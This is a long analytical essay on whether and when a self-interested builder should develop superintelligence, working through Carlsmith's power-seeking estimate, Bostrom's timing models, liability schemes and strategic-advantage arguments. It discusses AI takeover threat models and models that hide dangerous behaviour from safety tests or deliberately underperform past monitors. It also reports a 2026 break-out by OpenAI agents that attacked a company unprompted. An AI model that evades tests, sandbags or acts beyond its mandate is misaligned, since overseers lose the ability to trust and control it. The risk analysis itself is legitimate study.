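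Passing safety tests can be weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can hide what it is doing. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes the tests 95% of the time and a dangerous one 70% of the time. A pass would lower the builder's estimate only to 7.6%. A clean report from monitoring is also weak evidence if monitors mostly miss models that deliberately hold back.

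### Multiplying through an argument

Another approach is to break the path to catastrophe into steps. Carlsmith's 2021 report does this for AI that seeks power over people against its makers' intentions. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that step.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
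|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at powerful tasks becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a tempting one that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
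| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A builder should adjust the 5%, because it allows for the chance that nobody manages to build such AI or has much reason to, whereas the builder wants to know what happens if it succeeds. If we take the first two steps as given, the last four multiply to about 10%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, which becomes more than 19% on this basis if the first two steps keep their old probabilities.

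Different builders may also care about different rows. Given the first two steps, the chance of at least $1 trillion of damage is 26%. A failure of that size could bankrupt a company if its own AI were responsible, but the company's chief executive would probably survive it. The relevant risk might therefore be 26% for the company and 10% for its chief executive.

Multiplying in this way can make a risk look too small. Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so every additional step lowers the result. If someone never goes above 80% for any step, the result can't exceed about 26% with six steps, or about 11% with ten. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps.

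People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, and each of two safeguards has an 80% chance of failing if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that both fail is 34%, not the 25% you get by multiplying 50% by 50%. This is because the failure of the first safeguard is a sign that AI is hard to control, which makes the second more likely to fail too.

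But using fewer steps can make the risk look too large, since readers may overlook how many things all have to go wrong in a single vivid story. Carlsmith also suspects that detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, and says he discusses them mostly with people who already worry about AI. He restated the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep the numbers consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence for that figure. When he used low and high estimates for the six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

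### The case against catastrophe

A sceptic needs only one weak step in this argument, and the claim that AI will seek power is a good candidate. The usual reasoning is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI will want it whatever else it wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) discusses two philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, who find that the arguments for this claim don't support it. The theorems that are supposed to prove it make fairly specific assumptions about the AI's goals or surroundings. Tarsney thinks the claim has some truth but may predict little, because we often can't tell which option would give an AI the most power until we know what it wants. Tarsney is also unsure whether it will be hard to train AI to want the right things.

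Even an AI that did seek power would have to get past many people who want to stop it. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to catch many problems and smaller accidents to give warning before the large ones. Companies also have strong reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the idea that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene among the most popular reasons for doubting that AI threatens human existence. The sceptic can fairly conclude that a catastrophe would require a motive that nobody has shown AI will have, followed by a long series of human failures.

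The sceptics' case is serious, and the events of 2026 partly support it. People discovered the break-out by OpenAI's agents, and it did not end in disaster. But the agents attacked a real company without being asked to, so an AI can do dangerous things without a general desire for power. The checkpoints also look less dependable if monitors miss most of a model's deliberate underperformance. And Tarsney finds that the power-seeking claim predicts behaviour better for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, the kind people fear most. The sceptics give good reasons to doubt that the probability of catastrophe is high, but weaker reasons to think it is close to zero.

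Swoboda and colleagues also examine the popular argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Even if this is true, it has no bearing on how likely extinction is, so a self-interested builder can ignore it when estimating that risk.

### The builder's own risk

Most published risk estimates are for AI in general, but a builder needs to know how much danger its own project would add. Suppose five equally careful builders fail independently of one another, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 20%. Each builder's own risk is then about 4.4%, so a builder that used the 20% figure as its own would overestimate its risk more than fourfold. The danger from the other four belongs in the value of abstaining, because the builder faces it even if it builds nothing.

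But some builders are more careful than others. Bengio and colleagues point out that the risk of losing control increases as a developer becomes less cautious, for example because of competition. If four of the five builders each had a 2% risk and the total were still 20%, the fifth would have a risk of about 13%. It could not excuse itself by citing the industry average of about 4%.

A builder should start from outside estimates and adjust them for what it knows about itself, such as how long it tests its models, how well it secures them and whether its staff can stop a release. It should also consider its position in the race, because the leader trains models more powerful than any handled before, while those behind it can learn from its accidents.

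### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Even after this work, a builder may be able to say only that its risk is somewhere between 1% and 40%, the range Carlsmith found. If its break-even risk is outside that range, it can decide without settling the dispute about probabilities. The company in the last section, with a break-even risk of 80%, should build whether the risk is 1% or 40%. A passenger in Häggström's taxi, with a break-even risk of one in four million, should refuse even at 1%.

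The company's chief executive, however, had a break-even risk of 5%, which is inside the range. If the chief executive has to decide at once, the relevant figure is the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Suppose the risk is either 1% or 40%. The average exceeds 5% if the chief executive thinks the 40% figure has slightly more than a one in ten chance of being right. Someone who thinks the pessimists are probably wrong, but not absurd, could therefore still have good reason to abstain.

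Bengio and colleagues prefer the precautionary principle, under which a developer facing an extreme danger of unknown likelihood should examine it carefully before taking any risk. This is sensible advice if the builder can wait without serious harm. But a builder that assumes the worst about building must also assume the worst about abstaining, including what rivals might do, so it still has to compare two dangers.

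Better evidence may be valuable when the break-even risk falls within the range of possible risks. Suppose a builder values success at 1, abstaining at 0 and catastrophe at −9. The break-even risk is then 10%. If the builder thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, the average is 16%, so without more evidence it should abstain and get 0. If research could reveal the true risk, the builder would go ahead only if it were 2%, when building is worth 0.8. The chance of that is 50%, so the research is worth up to 0.4, or 40% of the value of success. If the two possible risks were 12% and 30% instead, the research would be worth nothing, because the builder would abstain whatever it learned.

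The research may be worth doing even if it takes time. If a year's delay reduced the value of success from 1 to 0.9, waiting for the answer would still have an expected value of about 0.35, compared with 0 for giving up now.

But real tests are less reliable than this. If a test gave the right answer 80% of the time in either case, it would be worth only 0.12. If it were right 70% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the average risk after a pass would still be 10.4% and the builder would do better to abstain even then.

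## If the builder wants a longer life

The chief executives in the earlier examples had low break-even risks because they already live very well and have a lot to lose. But they will die within a few decades anyway. If superintelligence could cure ageing, a risk that would be absurd to take for another billion dollars might be worth taking for a longer life.

The fullest version of this argument is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the idea that AI might destroy humanity. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the table but will certainly die without it. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette, which assumes that someone who declines to play will be fine. Bostrom replies to the slogan that everyone dies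 if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day.

Bostrom asks what would be best for people now alive, leaving aside future generations, and doesn't discuss builders in particular. But the person who runs a company or a state is also alive now and can put their own numbers into the same calculation, though it doesn't apply to the company itself, because a company doesn't die of old age.

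### Now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73 years) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007), until an accident or something similar killed them. Bostrom considers this figure cautious because superintelligence might prevent many accidents too.

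If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching gives the builder an expected (1 − risk) × 1,400 years of life. This is more than the 40 years from abstaining if the risk is below 97.1%. The break-even formula gives the same figure if success is worth 1,400, abstaining 40 and catastrophe 0.

Bostrom's general condition for launching also allows for the quality of life:

risk < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

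*m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. When the yearly chance of dying is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so a life expectancy of 40 years means an *m*₀ of 2.5%, and one of 1,400 years means an *m*₁ of 0.07%. The threshold rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is also twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

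The threshold falls sharply if superintelligence doesn't cure ageing. Suppose it adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40. The threshold is then 33.3% if the quality of life stays the same, and 66.7% if it doubles. Even 33.3% is above the 10% to 25% chance of doom that Musk and Amodei have given. If they believe those figures and care only about how long they will live, this model implies that they should build.

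### How long to wait

A patient can also put off an operation until a better surgeon is available, though the disease might kill them first. Bostrom's second model similarly lets the launch date vary. The risk of catastrophe starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the usual rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that maximises life expectancy, and this table shows some of the results.

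| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

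Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, and the longest delays make sense when progress is somewhere in between. If progress is very slow, people gain almost no safety by waiting, and some of them die in the meantime. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting longer adds little safety.

We can see why by comparing what one more year of waiting costs and what it brings. Suppose the risk is 19% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting a year reduces it by about two percentage points. But a person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that had an 81% chance of going well, which costs them about two percentage points too. The gain and the loss are equal, so this is the moment to launch. In general, the model's assumptions imply that the best time is when the risk has fallen to

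(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

where *k* is the rate at which the risk shrinks (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). This launch risk is 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year, 19% if it falls by 10%, and 3.4% if it falls by 50%. If the risk is already below that level, the builder should launch at once.

People in the field disagree about how fast safety research can go. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk, which would put us somewhere in the lower rows of the table. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a builder who cares only about living longer should not wait that long. If the risk fell by 10% each year, a 50% risk would take 37 years to reach 1%, but this builder would launch after nine years, with the risk still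 at 19%.

### A builder in good health

These results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. That figure gives the right life expectancy but puts too many deaths in the early years. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die in a year, which is only 0.75% of the world's population. A healthy 40-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying each year, and most of the danger lies decades ahead.

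The difference hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it greatly affects the best time to launch. Suppose a 40-year-old chief executive has a 0.2% chance of dying this year, and that chance doubles every eight years, as it roughly does in adult life. This person also has about 40 years left. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, their best wait is about 13 years instead of eight months, and they would launch at a risk of about 5% instead of 19%. Unlike the heart patient, a healthy chief executive is unlikely to die soon, so they have less reason to hurry.

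Bostrom agrees that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so both groups should want an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied. Most of the people who will decide are rich, and unless they are old or ill, they should want a later launch than the average person does.

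### Impatience, better years and diminishing returns

The basic model gives a year of life in the 28th century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, 1,400 years count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. This lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%.

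Bostrom then adds two assumptions in turn. The first is that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. The second is that extra years have diminishing value, so ten more years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. The table shows how the best delay changes at each step.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 50% a year |
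|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it lowers the value of the distant centuries that the builder could gain from the gamble. But if life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

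Improving the quality of life further makes little difference. In the basic model with the risk falling by 10% a year, the launch risk is 18.6% if life afterwards is as good as now, and it can't exceed 19.2% even if life becomes ten thousand times better. Once the later life is much more valuable than the present one, only the chance of reaching it matters, and launching too early or waiting too long reduces that chance.

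The adjustment for diminishing value is mild. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. At the risk aversion used in the table, which Bostrom takes from health economics research, a person would accept the toss if heads multiplied their remaining years by slightly more than two and a half. With no discounting, that person's now-or-never threshold would still be 93%. Someone who would refuse the toss however many years heads added is far more cautious than this.

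### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Bostrom doesn't conclude that builders should launch as soon as they can. A third model divides the wait into the time until AGI is ready to deploy and a deliberate pause afterwards. Once the system exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use its help, whereas before then they can study only its weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects this to bring very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year before it slows.

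Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk starts at 40%, falls by a tenth each year before AGI exists, and by half in the first year after. A builder who takes three years to develop AGI and launches it immediately faces a 29% risk. A builder who develops it in two years and then pauses for one launches at the same time but faces a 16% risk.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and speeding up the earlier work to reach the pause sooner is sometimes worthwhile.

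This advice is good only if the finished system stays where its builder puts it. In the model, the danger comes at launch, but nobody had launched the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Someone could also steal the system during the pause. And the builder would have to stop when the prize was closest. Bostrom thinks that competition largely determines how fast companies reach AGI, but that the pause may be more a matter of deliberate choice. It's not obvious why competitive pressure would ease at that point. A company that has hurried for years to stay ahead of its rivals will probably find it very hard to wait while they catch up.

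The builder also doesn't have to fix the length of the pause in advance. In a version of the model with safety tests, the builder starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Even without any safety work between tests, one pass would lower the builder's average estimate to about 20%, and a second to 12%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails.

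Two passes are this informative only if very dangerous systems nearly always fail, as Bostrom assumes, and don't hide what they are doing. Bostrom also notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Would success bring a long life?

Developing advanced AI and keeping it under control would not guarantee a cure for ageing. Ageing may be harder to reverse than Bostrom supposes, or the treatments may take decades to develop and test. Bostrom himself expects clinical trials to slow medical advances from systems just short of AGI.

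This doubt alone weakens the argument only a little. If a successful launch has just a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves people with 40, success is worth 176 years on average and the threshold is 77%. The threshold falls much further when several doubts apply at once, as in these now-or-never calculations.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Success certainly brings 1,400 years | 97% |
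| Success has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years | 77% |
| The builder values only the next 100 years | 60% |
| The builder discounts the future at 3% a year | 44% |
| 10% chance, and only the next 100 years count | 13% |
| 10% chance, and 3% discounting | 7% |

A builder who thinks a cure for ageing is unlikely and cares little about living for centuries therefore has a break-even risk of around 10%, which is no higher than some builders' own stated estimates of the risk. Bostrom's 97% applies only to a builder who is confident of a cure and values later centuries of life nearly as much as the next few decades.

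Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026), a reply to Bostrom, denies that most people have such preferences. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Taken at face value, a 1% limit means that the person values 1,400 more years only about 1% more than 40. That would be a strange preference, though not an irrational one. More likely, many people don't believe that anyone can offer them the 1,400 years. A builder who does believe it could rationally accept a much higher risk than the public would.

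Medical advances could also extend life without superintelligence. If they gave people 80 more years instead of 40, the now-or-never threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%, but people would lose much less by waiting. In the basic timing model, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay would rise from eight months to six and a half years. Bostrom gives a more dramatic example, in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Most people now alive could then expect to survive a 50-year wait for superintelligence, and fewer of them would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today.

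AI just short of AGI could also raise death rates, by helping people make biological weapons or by setting off a major war. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be for the worse. Higher death rates would make a long pause more dangerous. A builder whose life depends on the outcome should therefore follow progress in ordinary medicine, especially any treatment for ageing that doesn't need superintelligence.

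### Children and posterity

A builder who also cares about other people may want to wait longer. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes a 55-year-old who can have AGI today at a 50% risk of extinction or in 70 years at a 1% risk. The selfish choice is AGI today, because the 55-year-old will almost certainly be dead in 70 years. That choice would be abhorrent to someone who gives weight to all the generations that could follow, because a 70-year delay is tiny compared with everything extinction would destroy.

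The example leaves out launch dates between today and 70 years from now, and a selfish person should probably prefer one of those. If the risk fell from 50% to 1% over the 70 years, by the same proportion each year, it would be about 24% after 13 years. A 55-year-old might have an 87% chance of living that long. Launching then would give them about 925 expected years of life, compared with 700 for launching today. The selfish and the altruistic builder would still disagree about the date, but neither would launch today.

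The post also mentions outcomes worse than death, such as an AI making people suffer for a very long time. If the catastrophe were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 49%. The selfish builder might not be able to escape such suffering by suicide, because a hostile superintelligence could prevent it.

Concern for their children affects when a builder would want superintelligence much more than whether they would choose it now over never. A ten-year-old with 70 years left has a threshold of 95%, so a parent thinking only of the child's lifespan would still prefer superintelligence now to never having it. But a ten-year-old can safely wait for decades, while the builder's parents can't. Bostrom argues that such concerns for other people largely cancel out, because people usually care about those who care about them. That may be roughly true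 of the whole population, but it is less likely to be true of a particular chief executive, whose parents may already be dead and whose children may be young.

Häggström objects that this reasoning covers only people alive today, so concern for later generations doesn't cancel out. Suppose a builder cares about humanity's survival after their own death as much as about another 1,400 years of life, and humanity would survive if nobody built superintelligence. The threshold is then 49% again. If the builder also values only the next 100 years of their own life, the threshold is 4%. A person with ordinary hopes for themselves and a strong attachment to humanity's future should accept very little risk, even on self-interested grounds.

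Häggström's other main objection is that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection is moral, so a purely self-interested builder could ignore it unless the people left out of the decision could punish the builder.

### Could a pause become permanent?

All these calculations assume that a builder who waits can launch later. If a pause might never end, the builder risks losing the cure for good. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that this would happen. According to the post, AI advances because chips steadily improve and investors keep putting in more money. The investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Once a pause broke that momentum, restarting would be difficult, and AI would rely on the slow improvement of chips.

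In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers the risk of an extremely long stop low, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never being warm again.

An earlier post, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites as precedents the government bans on human cloning and on editing genes that pass to later generations. It is unclear whether governments will ever lift those bans. But most people lose very little from them, so few press governments to end them. A ban on advanced AI would deprive companies of a product they have invested enormous sums in, and armies of a weapon, so the pressure to lift it would be much stronger, especially once a rival country seemed to be cheating. The argument about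 investment also seems overstated, since the chips, trained models and published methods would survive a fall in the stock market.

Grace is therefore probably right that humanity would eventually start again, but that could be too late for a builder who hopes to live to see it. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, more than half the people now alive would die during a 30-year interruption, and a selfish builder aged 55 should fear such an interruption almost as much as a permanent ban. wolajacy could be right about what a pause would mean for that builder, even if wrong about humanity.

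Suppose the risk is 20% today and two years of work would reduce it to 5%. With Bostrom's figures for mortality and lifespan, pausing to do that work is better than not pausing if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 12%. If the work would reduce the risk from 50% to 10%, pausing is better if that chance is below about 43%. A builder who fears a permanent stop should therefore still pause if the safety gain is large enough, and should prefer a pause that has a definite end or lets research on the existing system continue.

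This danger also arises mainly when everyone stops. If only one company stops, its rivals may still develop the cure, and its chief executive could presumably buy it from them. Bostrom's argument gives the chief executive a reason to want somebody to launch superintelligence, but not necessarily to be the one who launches it. Suppose the company could launch today at a 20% risk and a more careful rival could launch in two years. Even with a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the chief executive would live longer on average by waiting for the rival if the rival's risk were below about 16%. For a healthy 40-year-old, the rival's risk would only have to be slightly below 20%.

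## What winning is worth to the winner

A chief executive who expects to get the same medical advances no matter who builds superintelligence may still want to build it first, for money, security or power. How much risk that can justify depends on how much more money, security or power the executive can use, and on whether others will let the executive have it.

### Money

An extra $10,000 a year would transform the life of someone who lives on $10,000, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility.

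*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this idea to a hypothetical AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance per year of killing everybody. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times an average American's annual consumption. The expected loss from running the AI for a year is then 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6), less than the 10% gain, so it is worth running. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Once it is worth ten times their annual consumption, the expected loss reaches 10%, and society should switch the AI off.

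How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable (a risk aversion of 1), society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the AI had a 2% chance per year of killing everybody instead of 1%, society shouldn't switch it on in either case, because the first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while growth would add only 10%. Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

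In another version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
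|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, whereas doubling lifespans justifies a large one. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how long people can expect to live, while extra consumption soon adds little to well-being.

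Jones's figures are for a planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally and starts from the average American's consumption. A chief executive consumes far more. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives the average American 6 units of utility out of a possible 7, where death is 0. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, this person could accept up to a one in seven risk of death in exchange for infinite wealth. Someone who spends $4 million a year, a hundred times the average, already has 6.99 of the 7 units and should accept a risk of no more than about one in 700.

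With a risk aversion of 1, the same rich person could accept an 18% risk to spend ten times as much. But that value also implies that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. The higher values of risk aversion probably better describe someone who wants money to live on. They fit less well if the builder wants it for a space programme or to outdo another billionaire, because those uses can absorb almost any sum.

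### What a company can lose

Diminishing marginal utility does little to restrain a company, since its shareholders' second trillion dollars buys as much as their first. A company also has less to lose than the people it might harm. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid to the United States. A company worth a trillion dollars could perhaps pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, if investors still believed in its future afterwards, but not on the scale of Covid.

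Suppose such a company has a project with a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of causing a disaster on the scale of Covid. Success would add $0.5 trillion to the company's value and give its customers another $0.2 trillion in benefits.

| | Success (95%) | Disaster (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | +$0.5 trillion | −$1 trillion | +$0.425 trillion |
| Everyone, including the company | +$0.7 trillion | −$16 trillion | −$0.135 trillion |

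The project is good for the company but bad for society. The company breaks even at a 33% risk, while society breaks even at about 4%. The company also has too little reason to make the project safer. Reducing the risk from 5% to 4% would be worth $167 billion to everyone together but only $15 billion to the company, so the company would not pay for a safety measure that cost $20 billion.

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make companies bear more of the risk. Gabriel Weil proposes charging them extra for small accidents that could have been enormous. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of turning into a $16 trillion disaster, the company might owe another $16 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this could violate the constitutional right to due process, and that companies would struggle to work out from such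 awards how careful to be. The paper considers making the government the insurer of last resort instead, but concedes that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends copying the rules for nuclear power. An AI developer would be liable for a catastrophe whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit well above what it could pay by itself, and would have to carry insurance. Through its premiums, it would pay for some of the danger in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a loss of about $20 billion. But a fair premium for $20 billion of cover against a 5% risk is $1 billion, which would make almost no difference to a company that expects to gain $425 billion.

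Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, like the one for nuclear accidents. Unless the government charged builders for this protection, the backstop would make building more attractive. Scholars also disagree about whether insurers would make AI companies more careful. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a cautiously hopeful reply to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will set prices in a way that rewards safety. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability without fault could leave potential victims worse off if it raises their own insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth.

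Friedman would have the rest of the industry pay whatever the company that caused a disaster can't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. In the example, the company that caused the disaster would still lose only its own trillion, so its break-even risk would stay at 33%, but its rivals would have a strong reason to monitor it. The scheme would also favour abstaining, because a company that stopped developing AI would presumably owe little for other companies' disasters.

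No court could award damages after human extinction, so liability can restrain a company from risking extinction only through what the company pays beforehand, such as insurance premiums and penalties for near misses.

### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

For a builder that seeks power, the greatest prize would be a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument that the first builder of AGI would gain this advantage. AGI could do most or all human work, and huge numbers of AI systems working together could greatly speed up economic growth and research. The country that controlled them would soon have a much larger economy and much better technology than its rivals, and could use these to gain military superiority. If AI also improved itself, a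 small lead could become an enormous one within months.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the first company to reach advanced capabilities may also capture the entire market, because users, data and skilled staff tend to gather around the leader.

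Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that this argument combines several claims. They are that some possible AI would let a superpower dominate the world, that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying would be its best option even after rivals responded. Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to impose one's will, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These precedents may be misleading, though, because the United States could not easily disarm its opponents in those wars, and people hope or fear that superintelligence could do that.

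Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the winner would have a decisive advantage:

- A small lead may not be enough. If AI improves gradually, the leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead of its rivals, not one.
- Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to mass-produce them quickly.
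- Catching up may be easier than leading. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs, and each further step at the front may take more computing power than the last.
- A rival state could steal the model. On a scale that runs up to level 5, at which a company could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, experts generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3.
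- Rivals could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
- An explosion of self-improvement might create a huge lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a builder that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

In an illustrative table of payoffs, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first give a state 4 points for racing while its rival holds back, and 3 points if both hold back. Because of these doubts, they then lower the 4 to a 3, so that winning is worth no more than mutual restraint. They call the reduction modest and say that only the ranking of the outcomes matters, but the reduction changes that ranking. If the doubts lowered the payoff by only half a point, a state whose rival held back would still do better by racing.

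The lead over open-weight models is now about three months, which seems far too short for domination. The same lead could matter more later if AI sped up research. If research became ten times as fast, three months would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace. But theft could erase that lead overnight, so a builder would be unwise to assume that coming first normally brings a decisive advantage.

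### What a win may cost

A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has good reason to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states would have to strike before a rival finished its AI.

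Critics doubt that states could carry out this threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to find out how far the other had got, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that bombing data centres wouldn't stop people from finding more efficient algorithms, so deterrence would probably only delay advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the theory and its premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead permanent. Both sides may be partly right, since sabotage might well fail to stop a determined state but could still do the builder great harm.

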